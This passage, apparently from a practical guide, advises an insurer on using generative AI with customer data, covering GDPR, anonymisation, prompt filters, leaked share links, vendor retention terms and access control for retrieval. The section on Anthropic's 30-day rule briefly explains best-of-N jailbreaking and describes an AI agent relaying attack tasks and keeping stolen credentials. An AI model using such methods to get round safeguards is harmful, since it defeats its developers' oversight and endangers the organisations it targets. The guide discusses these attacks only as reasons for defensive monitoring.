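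A single licence therefore covers two columns of the table, and staff have to notice which mode they are in. Another Australian department reached the opposite conclusion about Copilot Chat. iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM* reports that the Attorney-General's Department has certified it for protected information, in cloud space that the department controls. Both rules may be right, because the departments may have set the product up differently. The insurer's approved list should therefore name a specific account and configuration, not just "Copilot".

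The same article gives a reason to mark some cells "yes". The Attorney-General's Department had earlier tried tools that staff could use only with information that was already public. These were of limited use because most of the staff's work involved other data. An official said this at a Google event, where speakers can be expected to favour approved cloud tools, but it seems right. An insurer's handlers write about customers, so an assistant that can't receive customer information can't help them much.

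Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD, published a checklist in March 2025 that leaves the details to each firm. According to the PCPD's *Fostering AI Security* (2025), it recommends that a policy specify the permitted tools, purposes, users and devices, where staff may store outputs, and the types and amounts of information they may enter. The insurer's table limits the amount to one claim at a time because a leak of 5,000 exported claim notes would be much worse than a leak of one, even though both are in the same class. The checklist also treats an unauthorised input of personal data as an incident that employees must report. The insurer should adopt this rule and make reporting easy, because it may have only a short time to notify the data protection authority.

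The commissioner's own inspections make the need for such a checklist fairly clear. *PCPD's Checklist on Guidelines for the Use of Generative AI by Employees* (Wong, 2025) reports that 24 of the 60 organisations the office checked in 2025 collected or used personal data through AI, and nine of those 24 had no AI policy.

A small firm may not need a table. *AI usage guidance*, from the digital agency dxw, lets staff enter sensitive information only in an account that the firm or its client owns, and tells them to turn off remote logging and the use of their data for training. These few lines cover the most important boundary in the insurer's table, between the first and second columns.

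### Data protection law and the prompt

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any prompt that contains information about an identifiable person. Under its principle of data minimisation, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. For Mr Hale's letter, the assistant needs the cause of the damage, the relevant clauses and the decision, but not his date of birth, his bank details or the note about an argument with his neighbour in 2019. A handler who attaches the whole claim file because it's quicker probably breaches this principle, even if the tool is approved for every document in the file. The insurer can make this less likely by having the assistant load only the surveyor's report and the decision unless the handler adds something.

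The insurer also needs a lawful basis, which is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Two could fit the letter. One is that the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned, and settling Mr Hale's claim is part of his insurance contract. But the insurer wrote such letters without AI for decades, so a strict reader could deny that sending his details to a model is necessary. This ground also doesn't cover the neighbour in the claim notes, who isn't a party to the contract. The other ground is legitimate interests, which requires the insurer to identify its interest, explain why it needs these data to pursue it, and weigh that against the interests of the people concerned. This takes more paperwork but fits AI drafting better. Relying on consent would require a second way of handling claims, because customers must be free to refuse or withdraw it.

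Health data need a further condition besides a lawful basis, such as explicit consent or the handling of legal claims, and national rules for insurers differ. This is another reason to put medical reports in a separate class. The insurer settles the lawful basis once for each task and records it in the register, so handlers don't have to work it out for each prompt. A handler who keeps to the registered task stays within that basis. Using the same claim notes later to train a model is a new purpose, and the insurer has to repeat this process for it.

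Under the GDPR, a firm must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, such as large-scale use of health data. The assessment describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the firm must consult the data protection authority before it goes ahead. One assessment can cover a group of similar operations, so the insurer needs only one for the letter assistant, and it needs none for polishing a web page. If the answer to the intake form's first question, about personal or confidential information, is yes, it makes sense to check whether an assessment is due. Australia's finance department similarly requires staff to complete a short privacy assessment and consult the privacy team before they use personal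 information with the full Copilot licence, according to IDM.

In October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed a position on simplifying these rules. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the states want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The proposal would also streamline impact assessments, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Until the negotiations finish, the insurer has to follow the existing text.

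### Why deleting the name isn't enough

Deleting the names from a text is rarely enough to make it anonymous, as the lawyers Fritz and Pfleger (2026) point out, because a combination of details, a link to another dataset or an inference can still identify someone. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the European Data Protection Board put out for consultation in July, defines data as anonymous only if they don't relate to an identified or identifiable person. Many employees assume that removing the name is enough. If they were right, the table would matter much less, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data.

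Suppose a handler deletes Mr Hale's name and address from her notes. Her notes still include the town, the boiler leak in March and the slate kitchen floor it ruined. If the insurer covers 200,000 homes, perhaps 300 had a boiler leak that month. Four of those might be in the same town, and only one of the four has a slate floor. His plumber would recognise him at once, and a neighbour might too. No single detail identifies him, so software that searches for names and account numbers would let the text through.

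Identifiability also depends on who has the text. The draft guidelines follow an EU Court of Justice ruling that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). A vendor that knows nothing about kitchen floors in Mr Hale's town might have no realistic way to identify him. The insurer can look up the claim in a minute, so the text is still personal data for the insurer, and its own duties still apply.

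The complaints team that wanted to summarise the month's complaints with the names removed answered no to the question about personal information. That was probably wrong, because the dates, places and unusual misfortunes in complaints can identify people even without names, and the team could match them to the originals it holds.

Removing names is still worthwhile, because a leaked text does less harm without a name and the assistant can draft the letter without one. Software can replace the name with a placeholder before the prompt leaves the firm and restore it when the draft returns. This is pseudonymisation, which reduces the risk but leaves the data personal for anyone who can reverse it. Full anonymisation suits statistics better than letters, because removing everything that could identify Mr Hale would also remove the details the assistant needs to write the letter.

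### What staff know about the tools

Staff are more likely to follow the table if they understand what happens to the text they enter, and many don't. In about early 2024, when few firms had business accounts, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work (*Chat First, Worry Later*, 2026). Participants judged eleven statements about ChatGPT's handling of data, mostly drawn from OpenAI's privacy policy, as true, false or unsure. On average they got 36% right, below the 50% expected from guessing true or false at random, partly because "unsure" counted as wrong.

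Ninety percent of respondents wrongly believed that the privacy policy guaranteed the anonymisation of personal information, which it mentions only as a possibility. The paper doesn't make clear whether this figure includes people who answered "unsure". Eighty-four percent were wrong about whether OpenAI promises to secure online communication channels. These mistakes make people less careful, because a handler who thinks the vendor will remove Mr Hale's name has little reason to do it herself.

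Of the participants, 103 knew of a policy on generative AI at their workplace. The most common rule, which 47 of them reported, was to anonymise or de-identify whatever they entered. Judging by Mr Hale's floor, this is one of the hardest rules to follow correctly, and only 12 participants said they had to be trained before using the tool.

People with a policy scored 39% on the quiz and people without one scored 34%, a difference of about half a question out of eleven. Having a policy accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores (standardised coefficient β = .15, where 0 means no link). People with a policy also used ChatGPT for more kinds of task, 3.3 on average compared with 2.7 for the others (β = .23).

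Nirschl and colleagues interpret this as evidence that policies educate staff and encourage them to use the tool more widely. They may be right, but the survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether the policies came first. The paper acknowledges that a firm that worries about privacy may both write a policy and hire people who know more about privacy. A firm whose staff already use ChatGPT for many tasks also has more reason to write a policy. The "no policy" group includes people who hadn't heard of their firm's policy, and they may not read privacy terms either. A third of the participants worked in IT and technology, where both policies and knowledge may be more common, but the researchers didn't include sector in their analysis.

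The wider use in the survey is still mildly reassuring for a manager who fears that rules will stop staff from using AI. To learn more about cause and effect, the insurer could introduce its table in a randomly chosen half of its teams a month before the rest, then give everyone the same short quiz.

### Screening prompts automatically

Even well-informed employees make mistakes. Nirschl and colleagues recommend filters on the user's own computer that remove sensitive data before a prompt reaches a cloud service. Like the insurer's upload control, these filters can also block a prompt or warn the sender. Their usefulness depends heavily on how rare restricted data are.

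Suppose the insurer's staff send 20,000 prompts a day and 1% of them, or 200, contain restricted data. A filter that catches 90% of these finds 180 and misses 20. If it wrongly flags 2% of the other 19,800 prompts, it also raises 396 false alarms. Fewer than a third of its 576 daily alerts are then real.

| | Restricted | Not restricted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 396 | 576 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 19,404 | 19,424 |
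| Total | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

Despite its apparent accuracy, the filter would create a lot of review work. At two minutes per alert, review would take more than 19 hours a day, which is work for at least two full-time employees. They would spend most of that time reading colleagues' harmless prompts, which also burdens those colleagues. If training halved the number of restricted prompts, the share of alerts that are real would fall further, to about 18%, because the number of false alarms would hardly change.

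The insurer could make the filter less sensitive. If it caught 70% of restricted prompts and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the rest, it would raise 239 alerts a day, of which 140 would be real. But it would miss 60 restricted prompts a day instead of 20. These rates are invented, and the insurer should measure its own before choosing a setting. Sampling unflagged prompts would be slow, since in the first example only about one in a thousand is restricted. Writing a few hundred fake medical reports and bank letters and counting how many the filter misses would be quicker.

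It makes more sense to send most alerts to the person who wrote the prompt. Spread over 2,000 staff, 576 alerts a day come to about one per person every three or four working days, which is tolerable. The handler knows whether she has attached a medical report, so she can judge the alert in seconds. The filter should block a prompt outright only when the match is nearly certain to be correct. A European bank account number (IBAN), for example, contains two check digits, so software can reject about 99% of random strings in the same format. Health information often has no fixed format, and many filters would miss a sentence such as "She hasn't been able to lift her left arm since the ceiling came down", which contains no diagnosis or medical term.

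### Share links

A prompt filter doesn't control what staff do after the chatbot answers. Most chatbots have a share button that copies a conversation to its own web address, so the user can send someone the link. Nolan (2026) reported in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* that, over a weekend in July 2026, Reddit users found that a particular Google search brought up a long list of conversations people had shared from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. At least 200 appeared, according to TechSpot, and some were also visible on Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo. Anyone could open them without logging in.

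The conversations included CVs, private addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Much of the material came from work. Cox (2026), in *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data*, found meeting notes and what seemed to be a dashboard for medical billing data. The search results also included artifacts, which are documents and small apps that people had made with Claude. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* describes business plans and diagrams of computer infrastructure. Axios could still find artifacts on the Monday, after the conversations had disappeared from Google.

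Anthropic said that nothing had gone wrong with its systems. It said that conversations are private unless the user makes them public by sharing them, and that it gives search engines no list of shared links. Nobody can guess a link, so a search engine can find one only after somebody has posted it somewhere search engines visit, such as a forum.

The critics thought this blamed users too much. Schneier (2026), in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, summarized the company as saying that this wasn't its problem. TechSpot pointed out that Claude told users "anyone with the link" could view a conversation but didn't clearly warn them that the link could appear in search results. Many people would take that label to mean only the person they send the link to.

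A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell search engines not to visit certain pages, and a "noindex" mark to tell them not to list a page. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found both on Claude's shared conversations on 27 July. The two conflict because a search engine that obeys robots.txt never opens the page, so it never reads the "noindex" mark. It may still list the address if it finds a link elsewhere. It isn't clear whether the mark was there before the weekend, so this conflict may not have caused the exposure.

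Anthropic's account and the technical objection can both be true. People probably did post many of the links where search engines could find them, and better settings could have kept those links out of the results. Who was to blame hardly matters to the insurer, because similar things have happened at other companies. Nolan reports that nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations reached Google in the same way, and that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had the problem too. The insurer can't control a vendor's search settings or stop the recipient of a link from posting it.

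Staff should therefore make a public link only to something they could put on the insurer's website. Search Engine Journal gives much the same advice. This rule is stricter than most cases require, since a link that one handler emails to another will probably never reach a search engine. But a handler who shares a link to show a colleague one paragraph also shares the rest of the conversation, including any claim notes she pasted into it. She can instead copy the paragraph into an email or use a sharing option that requires a company login. The insurer should turn off public links wherever a product lets administrators do so.

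If someone has already made such a link, she should turn off sharing straight away and report it. Removal from Google isn't enough, because Nolan found that many of the Claude links still worked for anyone who had them after the conversations disappeared from the search results. Turning off sharing for a Claude conversation also doesn't unpublish artifacts made in it, so she should unpublish those separately. Other people may have saved copies by then, so the insurer should assume that someone has read the conversation and work out which customers are in it.

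## Checking what the vendor does with the firm's data

The insurer's table lets handlers put claim notes into an approved business account. The insurer can defend that rule only if it knows what happens to the notes afterwards. The vendor of the letter assistant may send the notes to another company's model, which may run on a third company's machines, and any of the three could keep a copy.

### Eight questions for the contract

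The insurer can work through the questions below in order. The right-hand column gives the answers for OpenAI's API, which other software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. A vendor building a letter assistant would probably use a service of this kind. OpenAI publishes these terms on a page for programmers.

| Question | OpenAI's API terms |
|---|---|
| Does the vendor train models on what the firm sends? | No, unless the customer opts in |
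| How long does it keep prompts and answers? | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse; longer for some features |
| Which of its staff can read them? | It depends on the retention setting; under one setting, staff may review flagged content |
| Where does it store and process them? | In a region the customer chooses, but most regions cover storage only |
| Which subcontractors receive them? | OpenAI uses subcontractors, including Cloudflare for network traffic |
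| How can the firm delete them? | The logs expire, but the customer has to delete stored files and conversations |
| What if the law requires the vendor to keep them? | OpenAI may keep the logs for longer |
| How will the firm hear of changes? | In writing and in advance, if OpenAI withdraws zero retention for a model |

The insurer needs these answers for every company in the chain, but the assistant's vendor may be able to answer only for itself. The GDPR gives the insurer some leverage because it requires a written contract with any company that processes personal data on the insurer's behalf. The contract must cover subcontractors, audits, and the return or deletion of the data when the service ends.

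If a customer chooses the United Kingdom as its data region, OpenAI stores the customer's text there but may run the model elsewhere. In its European region, OpenAI both stores the text and runs the model. Account details, usage statistics and billing records can leave any region. The insurer should therefore ask where the vendor runs the model as well as where it stores the text.

When data is deleted depends on which features the assistant uses. If its programmers upload claim notes to OpenAI's file storage, the notes stay there until someone deletes them, even though the logs expire after a month. OpenAI lets customers set an expiry date for files, which is safer than relying on someone to delete them.

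Vendors often put their terms on web pages they can change. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* said prompts were kept for "trust and safety purposes". A later version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, says they are kept "to support our safety work". The change may mean nothing, but a customer that relied on the page might never have noticed it. The insurer should write the important terms into the contract itself and keep dated copies of any pages the contract refers to.

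### Why "not used for training" doesn't mean "not retained"

A vendor that promises not to train on prompts can still keep them, so an intruder could steal them, an employee could read them, or a court could demand them. A promise not to retain prompts deals with most of these risks because the vendor keeps no copy. But a vendor could in principle train on a prompt before deleting it, and models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so the insurer needs both promises. By default, OpenAI's API comes with only the promise not to train on prompts.

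The second promise, usually called zero data retention (ZDR), is a contract term under which the vendor doesn't keep prompts or outputs after answering, apart from stated exceptions. OpenAI grants it only to customers it approves. Even then, it may hold encrypted data derived from a prompt in a cache for up to 24 hours, and it keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Some features, such as file storage, still keep data when ZDR is on. Anthropic also makes exceptions for usage metrics that administrators choose to log and for anything a web search passes to other companies' websites.

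A customer can't confirm from outside that a vendor has deleted data, but it can read auditors' reports and check that the zero data retention (ZDR) setting is on. That check is worth repeating because OpenAI lets administrators turn ZDR off for a single project.

Consumer accounts have weaker terms than business accounts. OpenAI promises not to train, by default, on data from its business products, which include ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. Among its ChatGPT plans for companies, only Enterprise and the healthcare version let the customer control how long OpenAI keeps data. If the insurer bought ChatGPT Business for a small team, it would get the training promise without that control. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that zero data retention (ZDR) isn't available on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. On those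 plans, a setting that the employee controls determines whether OpenAI trains on the data. Anthropic also keeps conversations from its consumer plans, which are Free, Pro and Max. "Pro" is a consumer plan at both companies, though an employee who pays for it may well think she has bought the professional version.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. It required all prompts and outputs from both models to be kept for 30 days, including for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements and those using the models through a cloud host. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reported that the rule overrode existing ZDR agreements and had no opt-out. Customers could keep ZDR for older Claude models, but their agreements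 did not extend it to the new ones.

Anthropic argues on safety grounds that some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each variation has a 1 in 500 chance and the attacker sends 1,000, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (499/500)^1000, or about 86%. Software that can compare a month of requests can flag the repetition, while software that checks each request alone and then discards it has to catch every one from its wording. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

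Monitoring over time may matter even to an insurer that uses AI only to draft letters. If a thief stole the insurer's access key and used its account for an attack, the insurer might learn of it through that monitoring.

By default, Anthropic also barred its staff from reading the retained text. But a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in controlled circumstances, such as when software had flagged it, and a log that they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required otherwise.

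Many customers still objected, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges several of their reasons. A firm that lets another company hold its clients' data may have to notify all those clients and amend their contracts. Some material, such as privileged legal documents, is subject to rules that don't allow a reviewer at Anthropic to see it. The GDPR lets a firm use a processor that keeps data for a limited time if there is a lawful basis, a proper contract and a genuine need, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the problem when it describes such storage as a violation. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* is more accurate when it calls retention by the provider "awkward to sign off". The insurer, for example, would probably struggle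 to explain why drafting a letter about a kitchen floor requires another company to keep a copy on its servers for a month.

Forrester also noted that firms that had never chosen Fable 5 could still be affected, because any of their suppliers could switch to it overnight. If the letter assistant's vendor had done so in June, another company would have started keeping Mr Hale's claim notes for 30 days without any decision by the insurer. The contract should require the vendor to get the insurer's agreement before changing the model or the retention terms.

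### OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's concession

In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", Axios reported. OpenAI took advantage of this on 19 August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the prompts and answers in storage that it controls, and OpenAI's software looks for patterns across them. If the software finds one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. OpenAI can act on that information, and the customer can choose to show OpenAI the conversation to appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the prompts and answers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

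The Next Web pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could yet check the central claim because the company hadn't published the technical details. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports that the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia thought the design was feasible but hard to verify. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on signals derived from customers' text and differed mainly over who kept the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough of the text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert, which leaves most of the investigation to the customer.

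Anthropic gave way on 1 September and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which also lets customers keep the monitored text in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. The software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any alert to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the text. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ZDR. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers.

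The concession suggests that the safety case is stronger for monitoring over time than for keeping a copy on the developer's servers. It doesn't show that the new design detects attacks equally well, because Anthropic also had commercial reasons to change the policy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sending alerts to the customer works well against a stolen key or a rogue employee, but less well if the customer is the attacker, because detection then depends largely on what else the developer can see.

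### What customers could use by December

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November. Pogorelec says eligible organisations can use it through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and the version of Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry, which Anthropic had promised in September, was not yet available. Customers could fetch alerts from their storage or feed them into their security software, and the alerts contained no prompts or answers.

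The 30-day rule remained the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models subject to it, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were added on 9 November. The interim zero-data-retention (ZDR) option also covered Fable 5.2, but only for a limited time and only for a customer's own internal applications. Anthropic may withdraw the option. Some products built on Claude could extend it to their own business customers under separate terms.

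OpenAI's system had also moved beyond a preview by November, when its API documentation included ZDR with Private Safety Processing as a setting, with a setup guide and a technical white paper. The documentation also lets OpenAI make models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after written notice. OpenAI would then keep those customers' text on its own infrastructure, encrypted and closed to human reviewers unless the law required otherwise. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep text that its software flags and have staff read it. The two companies' terms had therefore become much more alike than their August statements suggested.

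Both companies describe customer-controlled storage as "zero retention". Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, objected before the launch that a mandatory copy is still a copy, wherever it is stored. The objection is right, because a month of prompts in the insurer's own cloud account is personal data that the insurer has to secure, delete on time and search if Mr Hale asks what it holds about him. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that the customer has to staff the alert queue. This adds little work for a large bank with a security team on duty at night, but at the insurer an alert on Friday evening may wait until Monday.

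### What a contract can't prevent

A court can override a deletion clause. In May 2025, the US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order covered consumer accounts, the plan now called ChatGPT Business, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with ZDR. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September, but it had to keep what it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers suing it 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

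A small firm on that plan might have told its clients that OpenAI deleted chats within 30 days. For several months this was untrue, although OpenAI hadn't broken its contract. The insurer can ask a vendor to tell it about such orders where the law allows, and to contest unreasonable ones. ZDR protects the insurer better, because a vendor can't preserve text it no longer has. If the copy is in the insurer's own cloud account, a court can still order the insurer to preserve it, but the insurer will know about the order and can argue its own case.

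A vendor may also go bankrupt. 23andMe, a genetic-testing company rather than an AI vendor, held very sensitive data when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and put its business up for sale. In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop it from selling customers' genetic data without their explicit consent. The bankruptcy court approved the sale anyway, and TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, bought nearly all of the business for $305 million. Customers kept the right to delete their data, but any data they hadn't deleted passed to the new owner.

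A business contract would usually give the insurer stronger rights than those customers had. But if a bankrupt vendor ignores a deletion clause, the insurer may become one creditor among many. The insurer is better off limiting how much data the vendor holds. At 20,000 prompts each working day, a vendor with 30-day retention holds about 440,000 prompts at any time. If it keeps them until someone deletes them, it holds about five million after a year.

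The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms, requires their contracts with technology suppliers to provide for the return of data if the supplier becomes insolvent or closes. Firms also need an exit plan for services that support critical or important functions. The insurer may not consider a pilot with five claims handlers critical, but it could easily consider the assistant critical once the whole claims department relies on it.

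A firm can lose access to a model even when the vendor is financially sound. On 24 September 2026, OpenAI shut down its Videos API, which other companies' software used to generate videos. The documentation had described a 48-hour period for downloading finished videos, and OpenAI has since added that this doesn't guarantee any access after the shutdown. A change in terms can also end access. If Anthropic withdrew interim zero data retention (ZDR) from an insurer whose rules forbid retention, the insurer would have to stop using the model, even though other customers could still use it.

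The insurer can prepare for this cheaply. It should keep its instructions, test letters and finished drafts in its own systems, and try the test letters on a second model once or twice a year. It should also make sure enough handlers can still write a refusal letter without help.

### Where to run the model

The insurer's assistant can use the model developer's own service, a model on a cloud host such as Amazon's or Google's, or an open-weight model on machines the insurer runs.

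| | Developer's service | Cloud host | Open-weight model run in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The developer receives the text on its own terms | The host receives the text, perhaps under a contract the insurer already has | The text stays inside the firm, if the firm secures its own logs |
| Capability | The newest models and features | Many of the same models, with some features missing or late | Usually some months behind the best closed models |
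| Cost | A price for each use | A price for each use, plus any storage | Machines and staff, even when nobody is using them |
| Skills | Managing accounts and contracts | Administering a cloud account | Installing, securing, updating and monitoring the model |

A firm can't always tell from a product's name which company receives its text. Under Anthropic's June rule, Amazon keeps the retained data from Claude on Amazon Bedrock. But Anthropic itself handles the retained data from Claude Platform on AWS, which customers also reach through Amazon's cloud. A ZDR agreement with one company doesn't necessarily cover the other. Anthropic's ZDR for Claude Code, its programming tool, applies only on Anthropic's own platform, so customers who use a cloud host have to check that host's policies.

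The cost of using a hosted model is easy to estimate because developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens when it came out, according to Forrester. At those prices, drafting a 500-token letter from 6,000 tokens of instructions, clauses and notes costs 8.5 cents. A firm making 1,200 such requests a day would spend $102 a day, or $25,500 over 250 working days. A much cheaper model would probably be good enough for letters.

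Running a model in-house means paying for hardware and for enough engineers to maintain it when one is on holiday. If this cost $300,000 a year, the claims department would have to send nearly twelve times as many requests before an in-house model cost no more than Fable 5, the hosted model. If the whole firm sent 20,000 requests of the same size each day, Fable 5 would cost $425,000 a year, but the in-house system would also need more machines.

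Confidentiality is therefore the main reason for the insurer to run its own model. No outside company could keep the text, change the retention terms or hand over the logs, and nobody could withdraw a model that the insurer had already downloaded. But the insurer would have to keep intruders out itself, which a large cloud host would probably do better than a new team of two. It would also have to find out where the model came from.

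A partial version of this needs far less capacity. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that detects and removes personal information in text. The insurer could run it, or something similar, on its own machines to replace Mr Hale's name and address before sending the prompt. The town and the slate floor might remain in the prompt, so the insurer would still need good terms from whoever received it.

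For the letter assistant, the insurer should choose a model on the cloud host it already uses, in its own account, with ZDR turned on and both storage and processing in the EU. It already has a contract with that host and staff who administer the account, so no new company receives claim notes to run the model. It should choose an older or smaller model that the 30-day rule doesn't cover. Turning a claims decision into a polite letter is not hard for a current model, and the insurer can test this by giving fifty old claims to both the cheaper model and Fable 5.2 and asking handlers to compare the drafts blind. If the cheaper model's drafts are clearly worse, EFS is worth the extra storage and the alert queue.

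The assistant's vendor would have to connect its product to the insurer's account and keep no copies of the insurer's data. Some vendors will refuse or charge more because they would rather resell access to a model. The insurer can then ask each company in the chain for the same eight answers in writing, but it should expect the contract to take more time than the connection would have.

Medical reports should stay out of the assistant during the pilot. If handlers turn out to need help with hundreds of injury claims a month, an in-house model for that work alone might justify the engineers it would need. After six months, the insurer can better gauge that need by counting how often handlers had to write the injury paragraph themselves.

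## Connecting AI to the firm's own documents and systems

A good contract limits what other companies can do with Mr Hale's claim notes, but it doesn't stop the insurer's marketing staff from reading them through the assistant. The risk within the firm depends on how the insurer connects the assistant to its files and what the assistant can do there besides read.

### How retrieval works

The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, describes the usual steps in its *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). The firm prepares its documents in advance, using software that removes page numbers and headers and splits each document into short passages called chunks. The software converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding and stores it with the text in a database called the index. When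 a handler makes a request, the software converts the request into an embedding too, finds the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it, and adds them to the prompt.

Splitting the policy badly can produce a wrong letter. If the software cuts it every 1,000 characters, the clause covering water damage may fall in one chunk and the exclusion for the appliance that leaked in the next. The search might return only the first chunk, which would make Mr Hale's boiler look covered. The DSK recommends chunks that are complete units of meaning. Even then, the search can miss an exclusion forty pages later that uses quite different words, because it finds text that resembles the request.

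For data protection, retrieval has an advantage over training a model on the same files, provided someone sets up access restrictions. The DSK points out that a firm can restrict who sees which parts of an index, but can't control which users get which facts out of a language model.

### Where access rights get lost

In the claims system, a handler can open only the claims in her own queue. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an officer who may see claim 4471 but not claim 4472. If the insurer copies both claims into an index, the copies don't automatically keep that restriction, because the search compares numbers that represent the text without checking who is searching. The software that does the copying usually has an account that can read everything, so the index may contain files that hardly anyone should see.

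The insurer can restore the restriction when it builds the index, or check it each time someone makes a request.

| | Rights copied at indexing | Rights checked at each request |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Each chunk carries a tag listing who may read it, and the search skips the rest | The claims system confirms that this handler may open the file now |
| Speed | Fast | Slower, with a check for every file found |
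| After a change in rights | Wrong until the next update | Correct immediately |
| Typical failure | An old tag lets the wrong person in | The claims system is down, so the assistant can't answer |

Suppose the insurer reassigns 40 claims during a working day and updates the tags overnight. By late afternoon, nearly 40 claims have the wrong tags. Their former handlers can still get passages from them, and their new handlers can't.

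Checking permissions only after the search can leave the model with too little text. If the search returns the ten closest chunks from all customers' files and the handler may open only one of those files, the model gets one chunk and probably writes a poor letter. Darapaneni and colleagues also consider this method too weak alone for regulated data, because a single faulty filter would let everything through. It makes sense to use both methods, with tags narrowing the search and a live check covering the few chunks about to enter the prompt. Restricted files can go in a separate index that the assistant can't search.

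Opening a file for one purpose doesn't justify using it for another, so *AGL-1* includes the business purpose in the check, along with the person's role, the data's classification and any time limit on access. A handler who also helps the pricing team would need a separate role for that work, with access to different files.

A language model shouldn't make these decisions. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a model-based filter on synthetic roles and got 85% of access decisions right, which it reports as too low for deployment. At 20,000 requests a day, the same accuracy would mean 3,000 wrong decisions, some exposing files and others refusing people who need them. *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fourteen access requests, five of which the policy required it to refuse. The model granted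 three of those five with conditions. Fixed rules outside the model, such as refusing any request without a stated purpose, corrected all three. Newer models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use one for a yes-or-no question that the claims system can already answer.

Who receives the output also matters. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that software should use a document only if everyone in the exchange may read it. A handler may be allowed to read an internal note about Mr Hale's claim, but a letter that quotes the note shows it to Mr Hale. He has no account in the claims system, so the software can't check his permissions. The insurer could instead mark documents such as the policy, the decision and the surveyor's report as fit to quote to customers, and let the assistant use only those for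 letters. The assistant would lose some useful background, but that seems acceptable for a letter.

### Files that were always open

An assistant can show an employee something she shouldn't see even when every access check works, a problem called oversharing. In 2021, say, someone in human resources saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff. Nobody else noticed, and the mistake did little harm, because finding the file meant knowing its folder and name. Then the insurer turns on an assistant that searches everything each employee can open. When a claims handler asks what team leaders earn, the assistant quotes the spreadsheet.

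The insurer should clean up its files before it turns on a broad search, in roughly this order:

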